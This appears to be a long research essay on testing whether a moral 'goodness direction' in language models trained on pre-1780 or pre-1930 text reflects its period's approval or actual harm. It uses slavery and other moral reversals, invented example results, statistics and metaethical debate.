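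Information in a prompt may have only a shallow effect, however. *Believe It or Not* (2025) compared putting false facts in a prompt with teaching them through further training on documents. Its truth probes responded to both, but telling the model that it might hold false beliefs weakened the effect of the prompted facts more than that of the trained ones. So if a page of testimony doesn't change *L*, it would be worth training a copy of the model on a few thousand pages before concluding that facts make no difference.

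### A worked example

Imagine an English model with a 1780 cutoff and a modern twin. All the results below are invented. An early cutoff makes training harder but supplies more reversed cases, because English law in 1780 still allowed people to hang for theft and barred Jews from Parliament. The researcher chooses twelve practices and groups them into seven families before scoring anything:

| Family | Practice | *L* |
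|---|---|---|
| Slavery | Keeping slaves | 0.22 |
| Slavery | Trading in slaves | 0.35 |
| Women's rights | A husband taking his wife's wages | 0.15 |
| Women's rights | A husband forcing his wife to have sex | 0.30 |
| Women's rights | A woman voting | 0.20 |
| Punishment | Hanging a thief | 0.62 |
| Punishment | Jailing a debtor | 0.30 |
| Sex | Sex between men | 0.05 |
| Sex | Contraception | 0.15 |
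| Children | Sending small boys up chimneys | 0.71 |
| Religion | A Jew sitting in Parliament | 0.25 |
| Animals | Setting dogs on a bull for sport | 0.44 |

The twin's *L* is above 0.7 for all twelve, so the sentences work. Removing the sentiment direction raises the score for keeping slaves only from 0.22 to 0.26. The cheering crew scores low on the goodness direction, so the direction does not simply measure reported praise.

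Ten of the twelve practices are below 0.5, on the period's side. A sign test gives the probability of such a result if each practice were equally likely to fall on either side:

*p* = (66 + 12 + 1) ÷ 4,096 ≈ 0.019

Twelve practices can fall on the two sides in 4,096 ways. Exactly ten are on the period's side in 66 of these, eleven in 12, and all twelve in one. If each practice is equally likely to fall on either side, the probability of ten or more on the period's side is 79/4,096, or about 0.0193. This would double to 0.039 if the researcher had not predicted in advance which side would win.

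The researcher then retrains the model with the dissenting writing removed. The score for hanging a thief falls from 0.62 to 0.33, while removing the same amount of ordinary writing about punishment lowers it only to 0.60. So the model's apparent agreement with the later view on hanging came mainly from reformers of the period. The score for the chimney boys hardly changes, from 0.71 to 0.69, so dissent does not explain that score.

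Adding passages to the prompt gives these results for keeping slaves:

| Passage before the test sentence | *L* |
|---|---|
| None | 0.22 |
| A dull passage | 0.23 |
| A sad passage about something else | 0.24 |
| A report that respectable people condemn slavery | 0.27 |
| An account of a slave ship, without condemnation | 0.49 |

The account moves the score about a third of the way towards the later view, but the report of changed opinion moves it very little. So part of the period's score for slavery seems to come from missing facts.

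The twelve practices are not independent, so a *p* of 0.019 is not enough to show that the direction matches the period consensus. A model could get all three results on women's rights from having learned one idea, that husbands rule their wives. If the researcher averages *L* within each family, six of the seven families agree with the period consensus. The probability of at least six agreeing by chance is (7 + 1) ÷ 128, or 0.063, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The direction leans towards the period consensus, but the evidence falls short of the standard set in advance.

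One more family on the period's side would have made it seven of eight, with a *p* of 0.035. The researcher has to fix the number of families beforehand, because adding families until the result passes makes it much more likely to pass by chance.

### How many cases are enough

There is a rough formula for what related cases are worth. If *m* cases have an average correlation of *ρ* with one another, they carry about as much information as this number of independent cases:

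*m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Seven of the twelve topics that Yakura and colleagues chose concern sex and family life. If the results for those seven correlated at 0.5, they would count as only 7 ÷ (1 + 6 × 0.5) = 1.75 independent cases. Even if the other five were independent, the twelve topics would count as about seven cases.

A small number of cases also makes it easy to miss a real effect. With twelve independent cases, at least ten must match the period to reach the 0.05 threshold. A direction that truly matches the period on 80 percent of practices would reach it only 56 percent of the time. With seven cases, all seven must match, and the chance falls to 21 percent. About twenty independent cases would raise the chance to 80 percent.

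There may not be twenty moral reversals in history to test. Adding more wordings of the slavery sentence makes the score for slavery more precise, but neither that nor retraining the model from a different random start adds another reversal. A test that uses the size of each *L*, and not just which side of 0.5 it falls on, could get somewhat more information from the same families.

Some designs can't reach statistical significance, whatever the data show. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* tested whether six moral concerns fall into two groups of three, as moral foundations theory predicts. There are only ten ways to divide them like this, so the lowest possible *p* was 0.10. Likewise, with four independent families, a perfect result in the goodness test gives a *p* of 1 ÷ 16, or 0.063.

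### What today's models allow

A researcher could start on parts of the test immediately:

| Step | talkie-1930 | TypewriterLM |
|---|---|---|
| Fit goodness and approval directions | Yes | Yes |
| Compare with a matched modern model | Yes | Not without training one |
| Search the training text for leaks and dissent | No | Yes |
| Retrain without dissent | No | Yes |
| Add facts or testimony to the prompt | Yes | Yes |
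| Test slavery | No | No |

Talkie is the better choice for a first attempt because it is more capable and has a twin. But its 1930 cutoff leaves few settled reversals to test. The best candidates are interracial marriage, forced sterilisation, rape within marriage and married women's paid work. The last two probably belong to one family, so there are about three independent cases, and even a perfect score would give a *p* of 0.125. The study could show whether the method works and report each practice separately, but it could not support a general claim about the direction.

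TypewriterLM's training text covers 1700 to 1913. To test more cases, a researcher could train new models on only the part from before 1850, with and without the dissent it contains. That cutoff is early enough to test a woman voting and a husband taking his wife's wages. *TimeCapsule* (2026) describes an existing model trained on books from 1800 to 1875, but that range ends about fifteen years too late to test suffrage.

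Small versions would be cheap to train, as Constantin's $80 model was, although preparing the text took more work than anything else. But a model that small might not interpret the test sentences correctly. TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and trained on about 140 billion tokens in total, or roughly two and a half passes through its corpus. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so this takes about 6 × 10²¹ operations, or very roughly 4,000 hours on one high-end graphics processor. The dissent experiment would need at least three such runs, though training only on text from before 1850 would make each one shorter.

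The slavery test needs a new collection of English text from before 1780. Qiu and colleagues used several public sources of dated writing, including Early English Books Online, which covers books printed up to 1700. Lüshi-1840 shows that a collection of this kind can be enough to train a working model, but nobody has shown that a model this small can reliably keep track of who did what to whom.

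## What it would mean if the direction sided with the period

Suppose a researcher runs the full test on a model with a 1780 cutoff and finds that *L* is close to 0 for slavery and most other reversed cases. *L* is 0 when the model treats a practice as the period did and 1 when it treats it as people do now. The simplest explanation is that the goodness direction represents approval. Writers before 1780 mostly accepted slavery and condemned robbery, and the model learned both attitudes from them.

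This explanation covers both slavery, which was accepted in the period, and women voting, which was not. It also fits Ramezani and Xu's finding that, in present-day models, the ethics direction aligned best with customs from the countries that probably supplied most of the training text.

But a direction that represents harm could give slavery the same score if something else went wrong. The model might be too weak to work out that selling a family harms anyone. It might have learned false beliefs about enslaved people, or learned from writers who paid little attention to what happened to them.

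These possibilities make the result weaker evidence for approval than it first appears. Suppose a researcher initially thinks the direction is equally likely to represent approval or harm, and expects it to side with the period 90 percent of the time if it represents approval. If a harm direction would side with the period only 10 percent of the time, the result raises the probability of approval from 50 to 90 percent. If weakness or false beliefs mean that a harm direction would do so 40 percent of the time, the probability rises only to 69 percent.

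### Whether the model can work out the harm

"He bought the family at auction and set them to work" doesn't mention that anyone suffered. To score the sentence as harmful, the model has to connect the sale with being unable to leave, and being unable to leave with misery. A story about a kidnapping usually makes these connections explicit.

A researcher can use wrongs that nobody disputes to check whether the model makes such connections. "The ferryman knew the plank was rotten and took the passengers aboard" mentions no drowning, but readers in any period would fear one. It should score below the same sentence with a sound plank. If the model can't separate many pairs like this, its score for slavery shows little about what the direction represents. Talkie's middling results on everyday scenes suggest that this could be a problem for a smaller model with an earlier cutoff.

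Weakness can't explain the whole result, though. A model that misses unstated harm should treat most calmly described acts as harmless. It would then side with the period on slavery but with the later view on women voting, because neither description suggests harm. If *L* is close to 0 for both, the model must have learned something against women voting.

### False beliefs or indifference

A model could also reason well from false information. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, compares two people who want to kill all Jews. The first thinks death is a just punishment for rejecting Jesus, and the second thinks all Jews belong to a conspiracy to overthrow civilization. Williams considers them about equally guilty, since both support the same atrocity. But they are wrong about different things. The second might have a fairly ordinary view of when killing is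 justified and a false belief about who is dangerous.

Defenders of slavery likewise made many empirical claims, such as that enslaved Africans could not learn or could not look after themselves if freed. A model that had learned these claims might treat keeping someone enslaved like keeping a child at home, and a direction that represents harm would then score slavery as acceptable. Opponents of votes for women made similar claims about women's capacity for politics.

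Philosophers disagree about how much such errors explain. Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, suggests that people who agreed on all the non-moral facts, including religious ones, would agree on almost every moral issue that comes up in ordinary life. He offers this as an expectation and doesn't try to prove it. If he is right, a direction that sided with the period could mostly reflect false beliefs about non-moral facts.

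Wilson gives a more mixed account of ancient slavery. Factual errors helped sustain it, such as the fear that art and science would end without a leisured class, but so did sadism, love of domination and indifference to other people's preferences, none of which requires a false belief. An owner can know how much a slave suffers and not care. *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?* raises the worry that people regularly do what they know is wrong, and that blaming past atrocities on false moral views is a comfortable way to distance ourselves from them.

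The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams thinks much of this ignorance was "affected ignorance", which means choosing not to know something morally important that would be easy to find out. Free Greeks benefited from slavery, so they had a motive not to look at it closely.

Benson, in *Culture and Responsibility*, doubts that this fits every case. Aristotle benefited from slavery too, but he considered objections to it, disagreed with the usual Greek justifications, and still concluded that some slavery was natural. Benson adds that oppression hides the evidence against it. An aristocrat who never worked beside slaves had few chances to see what they could do. A man born into slavery and raised to think of himself as someone's equipment might not have seen slavery as an institution people could change. *Vice, Blameworthiness and Cultural Ignorance* (2017) takes a position in between, arguing that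 people can be to blame for ignorance their whole culture shares, usually without having knowingly done wrong beforehand.

The test depends on whether the facts slaveholders ignored got into print, not on whether slaveholders were to blame for ignoring them. Moody-Adams's view suggests that many of these facts did, and Benson's suggests that many did not. English writing from before 1780 gives some support to both. Notices about runaways sometimes warned that the person could read and write and might have forged a pass. In the 1750s the philosopher David Hume dismissed a black Jamaican known for his learning, comparing him to "a parrot, who speaks a few words plainly". James Beattie attacked Hume's claims in print in 1770. But very few people who had been enslaved on a plantation had published an account of it by then.

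A model has no motive of its own to overlook these facts, but it learns to predict writers who did, because they had estates to protect. A researcher can look for false beliefs by having the base model complete factual sentences, such as one about what happens when a bondman's child goes to school. If the completions are accurate and slavery still scores as acceptable, false beliefs are probably not the cause. Inaccurate completions would be harder to interpret, because the model might only be reproducing what most writers said.

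A researcher can test for indifference by describing the same beating twice in the same words, once with a clerk as the victim and once with a bondman. If the bondman's beating scores as less bad, the model may be giving less weight to the same pain. Approval could also produce this difference, since writers objected more to the beating of a clerk, so the comparison needs other supporting evidence.

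### How people can misapply a concept

In 1818 a jury in New York had to decide whether whale oil was fish oil, because state law required an inspection of fish oil. A naturalist testified that whales are mammals, but the jury decided that the oil was fish oil. The jurors were right in their own sense of the word if "fish" meant any large creature that swims in the sea, but they were wrong about whales if it meant the kind of animal that cod and herring are.

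A direction fitted to texts about cod and cows, in a model trained on eighteenth-century books, would probably score a whale as a fish. The direction might represent a category that includes whales, so that the score is correct by that standard, or it might represent fish, with the model misapplying it to whales. The score would be the same in both cases. The approval explanation resembles the first case, because it implies that the model scores slavery correctly by the standard the direction represents. Alternatively, the direction represents goodness and the model misapplies it to slavery.

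Boyd defends a theory that allows for this alternative. He is a moral realist, who thinks there are moral facts largely independent of people's opinions. On his theory, a word refers to whatever property regulates its use. People recognise easy examples, correct one another and defer to experts, so what they say about the property tends to become more accurate over time. They can be badly wrong along the way. Biologists before Darwin had seriously mistaken religious ideas about species, but they were still writing about species.

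Boyd thinks goodness is somewhat like health. Health has no short definition. It is a group of features that usually occur together because they help to maintain one another. Goodness is a similar group, made up of things people need, such as friendship, control over their own lives and the chance to work with others, and the conditions that hold these together, such as mutual respect. An act is good to the extent that it promotes them. On this account, slavery was bad in 1780 whatever people wrote about it, because it deprived enslaved people of most of what they needed.

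Writers who defended slavery could still have been referring to human needs when they used the word "good". Boyd answers an objection about the divine right of kings in a similar way, by comparing that doctrine with racist writing about intelligence. The racist claims are false, but they refer to real intelligence, because people use the word accurately enough in other contexts. They also need that reference to work as propaganda, since saying that a group lacks intelligence helps to justify mistreating it only if readers already know intelligence as something real. By the same reasoning, Calhoun could defend slavery by calling it "a positive good" only because people normally used "good" for things that benefit someone.

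Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, instead identifies rightness with what people would rationally approve of if they counted the interests of everyone affected equally and had full and vivid information. A whole society can believe it is just and still fall short of this standard. Railton thinks such a failure can cause low morale, weaker authority and other signs of unrest well before anyone's beliefs about justice change. Newspapers reported escapes and revolts by enslaved people long before most of their readers opposed slavery. So a model could learn from these reports that slavery made people desperate, even if the writers approved of slavery.

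However, the possible causes of a model misapplying a concept are the ones already described: weakness, false beliefs, and indifference to some of the people involved. Boyd's and Railton's theories therefore don't predict different scores. They affect how we should describe the direction once we know why slavery scored as it did.

### Moral Twin Earth

A well-known objection to Boyd's theory of reference adapts a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the lakes contain a liquid that looks like water, and that the inhabitants call "water", but that has a different chemical make-up, which he called XYZ. Intuitively, their word refers to XYZ and ours refers to H₂O, so a visitor from Earth who says "that isn't water" doesn't contradict inhabitants who say it is. This fits the idea that a word refers to whatever regulates its use.

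In *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, Horgan and Timmons defend their moral version of the story, first published in the early 1990s. People on Earth call an act good if it produces the most happiness overall, while people on Moral Twin Earth call an act good if they could will everyone to act the same way. Both groups use the word to decide what to do and to criticise one another. Since different properties regulate the word on the two planets, Boyd's theory seems to imply that the groups are talking about different things. But if one group says it is good to kill an innocent person to save many others, and the other denies it, they seem to disagree.

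We can construct a similar case on Earth, using slavery. Suppose that respect for rank regulated the word "good" in 1780 and that human welfare regulates it now. Boyd's theory would then seem to imply that a slaveholder who called slavery good could have been right in his sense of the word, and that we don't contradict him when we say it wasn't good. Most people would find that hard to accept.

In *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, Väyrynen replies that critics have overlooked the part of Boyd's theory that says a word refers to goodness only if people's use of it tends to become more accurate about goodness as they keep reasoning. If both groups kept reasoning without bias and their views converged, the same property was very likely already regulating their use of the word, and Boyd's theory implies that they did disagree. If their views never converged, at least one group must have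 started with worse beliefs, reasoned by worse methods or used the word for a different purpose. In that case, Väyrynen argues, it is no longer clear that both groups are talking about the same thing, so the story is not a counterexample.

The reply seems to rescue Boyd's theory from the original story, but it makes the meaning of "good" depend on where further reasoning would lead. Boyd's interpretation of the old disagreement over slavery is that bias delayed agreement. A model with a 1780 cutoff can't confirm this, because its training text ends before most of the later reasoning. The wider debate continues in *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument*, which raises a similar objection about a single thinker's concepts and so doesn't depend on a disagreement between two groups.

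*Good on Twin Earth* (2014) suggests a different answer. People accept correction from scientists about what water is, but not about what is good. They change their views about what is good as their moral theories change. The paper concludes that moral words refer to kinds that matter morally, which may not be the kinds that matter for scientific explanation. If so, a researcher would need a moral theory as well as measurements to say whether a direction represents goodness.

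### Telling the explanations apart

A probe's score shows how the model classifies a particular act, which is more like a belief than a concept. On Boyd's theory, what a concept refers to depends on how people use a word over generations, and an activation doesn't contain that history. So a low *L* for slavery could not show that people in 1780 had a different concept of goodness from ours, because they may have had the same concept and applied it wrongly.

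Changing the model's information gives better evidence about the concept. Someone who learns that whales breathe air and suckle their young has a reason to stop calling them fish, unless by "fish" they just meant a large creature that swims in the sea. Adding facts about slavery to the prompt tests the model's concept in the same way. The table lists what each explanation predicts for this and three other observations.

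| Observation | Approval | Weak model | False beliefs | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisputed wrongs with unstated harm | Score as bad | Score as acceptable | Score as bad | Score as bad |
| True facts about slavery in the prompt | Little change | Little change | *L* rises | Little change |
| A report that opinion has changed | *L* rises | Little change | Little change | Little change |
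| Harmless acts that the period condemned | Score as bad | Score as acceptable | Score as bad if the period thought them harmful | Score as acceptable |

The harmless acts are especially useful because they have no victims, so indifference to victims can't explain why one scores as bad. If a woman voting scores as bad, either the direction represents approval or the model has learned that women's votes do damage. To distinguish these explanations, the researcher could add acts that people of the period condemned mainly as improper, such as a servant dressing like a gentleman. A direction that represents harm should score such an act as acceptable, though some writers claimed that even this endangered the social order.

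More than one explanation may be true. In the invented results for keeping slaves, an account of a slave ship raised *L* to 0.49. Missing facts would explain that rise, but about half the distance to the later view would remain. Indifference might explain the rest. Approval might too, if the report of changed opinion barely moved *L* because one report is too little to outweigh all the training text. Scores for the harmless acts would then help to decide between indifference and approval.

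### What it would mean for present-day models

If the direction in an old model represents its period's approval, a direction fitted to a present-day model in the same way probably represents present-day approval. Developers might want to use such a direction to check a chatbot's plans or steer its answers. It would work well for theft and cruelty, which almost everyone condemns. It would be wrong wherever today's consensus is wrong, and testing it against human judges would not reveal the error because they would probably share it. Someone who built such a system in 1780 would have seen nothing wrong when it scored slavery as acceptable.

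Williams gives two arguments that our society is probably making mistakes of this kind. He focuses on moral catastrophes, his term for serious, large-scale wrongs for which many members of a society share responsibility. The first argument is inductive. Nearly every past society has committed such wrongs, and many of the people involved sincerely thought they were behaving well. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams's parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted. He doubts that a society could go from such serious errors to a fully correct morality in one generation.

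This argument judges past societies by present standards, which may be wrong. But if those standards are seriously wrong, we are making serious moral mistakes, which is what Williams set out to show.

His second argument adds up separate risks. Suppose we are 95 percent sure that each of 15 practices, such as imprisoning so many people or doing so little about world poverty, is not a catastrophe. If the 15 judgments are independent, the probability that all of them are right is

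0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

so there is a 54 percent chance that at least one practice is a catastrophe. The figure depends on independence. If all 15 judgments were right or wrong together, the chance would be only 5 percent. Williams thinks that 54 percent is too low, because a full list would be longer and some of the risks are greater than 5 percent. Some possible mistakes also exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and punishing them too leniently, and the chances of such mistakes simply add up.

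Both arguments assume moral realism, as Williams acknowledges. They also don't show which practices are wrong, so nobody can use them to correct a direction. Williams recommends that societies invest in finding their moral mistakes and stay flexible enough to correct them quickly. This gives developers a reason to keep a goodness direction replaceable and to avoid relying on its scores for disputed questions.

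How much a period result should worry developers depends on its cause. If the old model was too weak to recognise unstated harm, the result would be weak evidence about present-day models, which are far more capable. If the old model had learned false beliefs, a present-day direction might still be wrong wherever today's writers are misinformed, but better information could correct it.

Indifference would be harder to correct. A present-day direction that shared the indifference of today's writers would give too little weight to whoever they overlook. People who had escaped slavery eventually published their own accounts, and later models could learn from them. But one of Williams's examples of a possible catastrophe is the treatment of farm animals, which can't write their own accounts. Railton makes a related point about children and future generations, who can't organise effectively on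 their own behalf. More training text would help in these cases only if other people wrote about the interests of those overlooked.

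## What it would mean if the direction sided with the later view

Suppose instead that the model with a 1780 cutoff gives an *L* close to 1 for slavery and most other reversed cases. Its goodness direction would then put keeping a bondman near keeping a kidnapped traveller, even though most of its training text treats slavery as an ordinary trade.

On the hopeful reading, the direction captures more than the moral verdicts of its period. What the model learned from stories about kidnappers and cruel guardians also applies to slavery, so slavery scores like kidnapping even though few writers before 1780 compared the two. A reader of the same books could then have reached the later view by applying standards already in them.

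Several less interesting explanations predict the same score, and a researcher would have to exclude them first.

### Later text and dissenting text

Leakage is the first explanation to check, because any text from after 1780 in the training data would mostly express the later view. If leaked text caused the result, *L* should be highest for the practices that later writers discussed most. Nineteenth-century writers, for example, argued constantly about slavery and much less about debtors' prisons. Besides searching the training data for later text, researchers can compare *L* for each practice with how often a nineteenth-century collection mentions it.

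The later view could also come from people of the period who already held it. A few dissenters could outweigh a consensus in the text because people rarely argue for something that everyone around them accepts. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 passages about slavery. In 950 of them, a merchant lists a cargo or an owner describes a runaway, without moral comment. Of the other 50, 35 condemn slavery and 15 defend it. The period accepted slavery, but 70 percent of the passages that judge it condemn it. A direction that represents approval could reflect those passages and side with the later view.

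Retraining the model without the dissenting texts would show whether a high *L* came from them. A check that takes less compute is to measure *L* for practices that almost nobody defended in print. Before 1780, writers who judged sex between men nearly always condemned it, so a high *L* for that practice could hardly come from dissent.

The model might also have learned to treat as bad whatever reformers attacked, which included many things that people still accept. Jonas Hanway, a London merchant who campaigned for child chimney sweeps, also published an essay in 1756 against drinking tea. If drinking tea scored as bad along with slavery, the direction would probably reflect the reformers' language.

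### Suffering, pleasant tone and wrongdoing

A direction that tracks suffering would score slavery as bad whatever people thought of it. The researcher can test whether it tracks anything more by scoring kind acts that hurt and wrongs that nobody notices. A ship's surgeon who takes off a crushed leg causes terrible pain to save the sailor's life. A guardian who quietly spends an orphan's inheritance while the orphan enjoys a ball causes no pain that evening. If the surgeon scores worse than the guardian, the direction measures pain rather than wrongdoing.

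A bondman with a kind master is a harder test. He eats well, nobody beats him and he seems content, but his master could sell him tomorrow. Most people today would still call this wrong, because he has no say over his own life. A direction that represents suffering would score his situation as acceptable, while one that represents consent should not.

Even so, a direction that tracks suffering would correctly mark most real slavery as bad, and suffering is part of why slavery is wrong. The direction would fail on wrongs that cause no visible pain.

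Practices that people once condemned and now accept are weaker evidence. A direction that tracks only pain would match the later view on women voting, because voting isn't painful. Weddings are happy occasions in most books, so a direction that tracks pleasant tone might also score an interracial wedding as good in a 1930 model, whatever writers of the time thought of such marriages.

### Contrast pairs chosen by people who know the outcome

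Everyone who builds this test knows how the argument over slavery ended, so a researcher might unintentionally fill the bad half of the contrast pairs with people locked in cellars or tied to trees. The direction would then partly measure confinement, and slavery would score as bad because of those examples.

Choosing among several sets of pairs makes this worse. Suppose each of ten reasonable sets has a 15 percent chance of putting slavery on the later side by accident. If the sets are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

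1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80

so a researcher who tries all ten and reports the best one will probably get the hoped-for result. Writing down the choice beforehand prevents this. It would also help to have the pairs written by people who don't know which practices the researcher will score.

Neither precaution deals with a subtler form of selection. The fitting set includes only acts on which the period and the present agree. Moralists before 1780 also condemned blasphemy, working on Sundays and insolence to superiors, but a present-day panel would reject those pairs. The remaining pairs are mostly about theft, violence and deceit, so the set leaves out the ideas about rank and obedience that helped to justify slavery. A high *L* would therefore show that the part of the period's morality we still share counts against slavery, even though the period's morality as a whole might not.

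To check, a researcher could fit a second direction to every item in a list of wrongs written at the time. The Westminster Larger Catechism, which British Presbyterians adopted in the 1640s, lists sins against each of the Ten Commandments, including both rebellion against superiors and "man-stealing". If *L* stays high for this direction, the result doesn't depend on our having picked the wrongs we agree with.

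### How leakage limits the update

Bayes' theorem shows how much these doubts matter. All the figures in this example are invented. Before the test, the researcher thinks the direction is equally likely to represent approval or harm. If no later text has leaked, a direction that represents approval sides with the later view 2 percent of the time, and one that represents harm does so 60 percent of the time, since weakness or false beliefs may still mislead the model. A serious leak is one large enough that either kind of direction would side with the later view 90 percent of the time. If ℓ is the chance of such a leak,

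*P*(later view | approval) = (1 − ℓ) × 0.02 + ℓ × 0.90

*P*(later view | harm) = (1 − ℓ) × 0.60 + ℓ × 0.90

The last two columns give the researcher's new probabilities after each possible result.

| Chance of a serious leak | Later view, if approval | Later view, if harm | Harm, after a later-view result | Approval, after a period result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 60.0% | 97% | 71% |
| 5% | 6.4% | 61.5% | 91% | 71% |
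| 10% | 10.8% | 63.0% | 85% | 71% |
| 20% | 19.6% | 66.0% | 77% | 70% |

If there is no chance that later text leaked into the training data, the direction is 30 times as likely to side with the later view if it tracks harm as if it tracks approval. A 10 percent chance of a leak cuts that ratio to about 6. The ratio for siding with the period's view hardly changes, because a leak makes that result less likely by nearly the same factor under both explanations.

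Improving the rest of the test cannot make up for the risk of a leak. Even if a direction that represents harm were certain to side with the later view, a 10 percent chance of a leak would limit the ratio to about 9 and the probability to 90 percent. The result also raises the probability of a leak from 10 to 24 percent, so the researcher should be more suspicious of the training text.

Other rival explanations would also make the harm explanation less probable. If dissent had a 10 percent chance of producing the result by itself and badly chosen pairs had a 5 percent chance, the probability of the harm explanation would fall from 85 to 75 percent. With leakage as the only rival, someone who initially gave the harm explanation a 20 percent chance would end at 59 percent. That starting point is defensible because present-day directions favour familiar customs.

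Scoring more practices in the same model helps little, because one leaked volume of reformers' speeches could affect them all. A second model trained on a separate collection would help much more. If both models sided with the later view, and their leaks and weaknesses were independent, we could multiply the ratios, which would raise the probability to 97 percent. But collections of old English books often come from the same scanned libraries, so the two collections may contain the same leaks.

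### Whether slavery's injustice helped to end it

If all these rival explanations were ruled out, the result would mean that text from before 1780 contains enough information for a model to group slavery with robbery and kidnapping. Moral realists such as Boyd might see this as a trace of a moral fact. They already offer moral explanations of history, in which a moral fact explains something else. *Moral Explanations* gives the example of a historian who claims that slavery's injustice contributed to its end.

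The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon defends such explanations with a test that *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin* quotes. If an assumption is irrelevant to explaining a fact, the fact would have occurred even if the assumption had been false. Sturgeon applies this to slavery. According to Peped's *Summary*, a set of study notes, he argues that the American antislavery movement would have grown more slowly if slavery had been less bad. So the badness of slavery seems relevant to explaining the movement's growth.

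*Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (Pomona College, 2022) quotes a passage in which Sturgeon also asks why widespread opposition to slavery first arose in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and why mainly in Britain, France, and English- and French-speaking North America. One answer is that slavery in the British and French colonies was worse than most earlier forms. The notes contrast this approach with that of Gilbert Harman, who thinks a person's psychology completely explains why they believe that burning a cat is wrong, and that they would believe it even if it weren't wrong.

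A researcher can run a small version of Sturgeon's test on a model by describing, in the same neutral language, a servant bound for four years, a serf who cannot leave an estate, and a slave whose children can be sold. If the scores fall in that order, the direction responds to the features that make one form of bondage worse than another. That result still wouldn't settle whether "worse" names a fact beyond those features.

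Joshua Cohen makes the historical claim in more detail in *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays*, as summarised in a review by Blake (2012). He argues that slavery was unjust because it worked against the slaves' material well-being, autonomy and dignity. The same facts made it hard to maintain, because enslaved people resisted at great cost to their owners and other people came to object on moral grounds. On this account, slavery ended partly because it was unjust.

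In *Moral Facts and Best Explanations*, Leiter (2001) sets a stricter standard. Moral facts have to be part of the best explanation, and a good explanation should cover many kinds of fact with few assumptions. Cohen's account relies on slavery's conflict with the slaves' interests, but Leiter notes that we can define interests without moral terms, as what people would want under suitable conditions. We can then explain the slaves' resistance by their desire to be free, without adding that slavery was unjust.

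Leiter also finds little use for moral facts in historians' work. Standard accounts of the end of segregation in the United States mention black voters who had moved north, black veterans denied promised benefits, and the government's wish to win allies in Africa and Asia during the Cold War. Thomas Haskell's account of the end of slavery is a possible exception, but Leiter thinks it may need only the belief that slavery was wrong, together with the growth of markets that made distant suffering more visible.

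Blake worries instead that injustice often survives very well. People are good at persuading themselves that whatever they already do is just, and many of slavery's worst features returned to the American South under segregation.

If the direction sided with the later view, the result would support the part of Cohen's argument that Leiter can accept. It would suggest that slavery's conflict with the slaves' interests left evidence in the written record, for example in notices about runaways. But the result would be at least as likely if Leiter were right, so it couldn't show that injustice explains anything beyond what that conflict explains.

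### Whether moral views converge on the truth

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer (2016) argues that people have slowly been discovering that liberal values are correct, much as they discovered what causes disease. By liberalism he means regarding people as moral equals, respecting each person's dignity and opposing needless violence. Over the past few centuries, views on slavery, torture, war, colonialism and voting rights have all moved toward liberalism in most of the world. Huemer doubts that so many changes would fit together so well if each had its own unrelated local cause.

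But the changes were related. Lucretia Mott and Elizabeth Cady Stanton, who organised the Seneca Falls convention on women's rights, met in 1840 at an antislavery convention in London that refused to seat women as delegates. Countries also copied one another, and Britain used its navy and treaties to press others to give up the slave trade. A shared cause can make many changes agree without making any of them correct, just as one leak can raise the scores of many practices.

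In *Testing Moral Progress*, Robin Hanson proposes wealth as the main shared cause. Countries differ in their values along a few broad lines, and one of these correlates strongly with average income. Countries move along it as they grow richer, and faster when their income jumps. Hanson adds that rational learning shouldn't produce a steady trend, because someone who expects the evidence to change their mind in a known direction should change it now. That argument seems too strong to me, because real learners are slow and biased, as Huemer accepts. Belief in germs also spread steadily for decades, even though people were learning something true.

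Cofnas offers another explanation of convergence on liberal values that doesn't involve moral discovery. In his account, many people favour these values out of self-interest, and people find it easier to empathise with strangers as societies grow richer and safer. He thinks neither process tracks moral truth, and concludes that convergence alone supports neither moral realism nor anti-realism.

A period-restricted model would add new evidence because its training text ends before most of these causes began. No text from before 1780 reflects the wealth of industrial countries or the pressure of a victorious abolitionist power. If the model's direction still scored the later view higher, growing wealth couldn't explain that score, though it might explain why so many people adopted the view.

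Sharon Street's debunking argument would still apply. Street argues that natural selection strongly influenced what humans value. If this influence had nothing to do with independent moral truths, it would be a remarkable coincidence for our values to match them. The claim that selection favoured people who could detect moral truths would need evidence, and Street prefers the simpler explanation that attitudes such as caring for one's children helped our ancestors to reproduce.

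Huemer replies that evolution cannot explain the liberal trend, because Americans turned against segregation within a few decades, far too quickly for genetic change to be the cause. Street can accept this, since her argument allows for culture and reflection to build on evolved tendencies. She can then ask how culture and reflection would lead us to independent truths if evolution does not.

The same problem applies to the model. Although it did not itself evolve, it learned from the writing of people whose dislike of pain had evolved, and the people who hold the later view share that dislike. The model's agreement with them is therefore not independent evidence of a moral fact. If realism predicted the later-view result 35 percent of the time and anti-realism 30 percent, again using invented figures, the result would raise someone's confidence in realism from 50 percent to only 54 percent.

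### Principles people already held

Anti-realists can welcome the result too. The later view may follow from consistently applying principles that people already accepted. Michele Moody-Adams understands much moral progress this way. On her account, reformers help people grasp more fully what existing moral ideas, such as justice, require, and they rarely invent new ones.

The Westminster catechism, for example, condemned both stealing people and receiving stolen goods, and anyone who bought a captive from a kidnapper seemed to be doing both. The Germantown Quakers made nearly that argument in 1688. A direction fitted to theft and kidnapping might apply the principle to buying captives, although most readers of the catechism did not. This would require only that people's values had consequences they hadn't noticed, not that moral facts exist independently of what people value.

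In 2004, Yudkowsky took a related idea further by proposing that an advanced AI should aim at "coherent extrapolated volition". This is roughly what people would agree in wanting if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were. A later-view result would be mildly encouraging for such proposals, because it would suggest that an extrapolation starting in 1780 could reach the later view of slavery. But scoring a sentence along a direction involves far less than extrapolating a whole society's wishes. The period's other principles might also have led to a different view, since a reader who cared most about obedience could have become more consistent by defending slavery more thoroughly.

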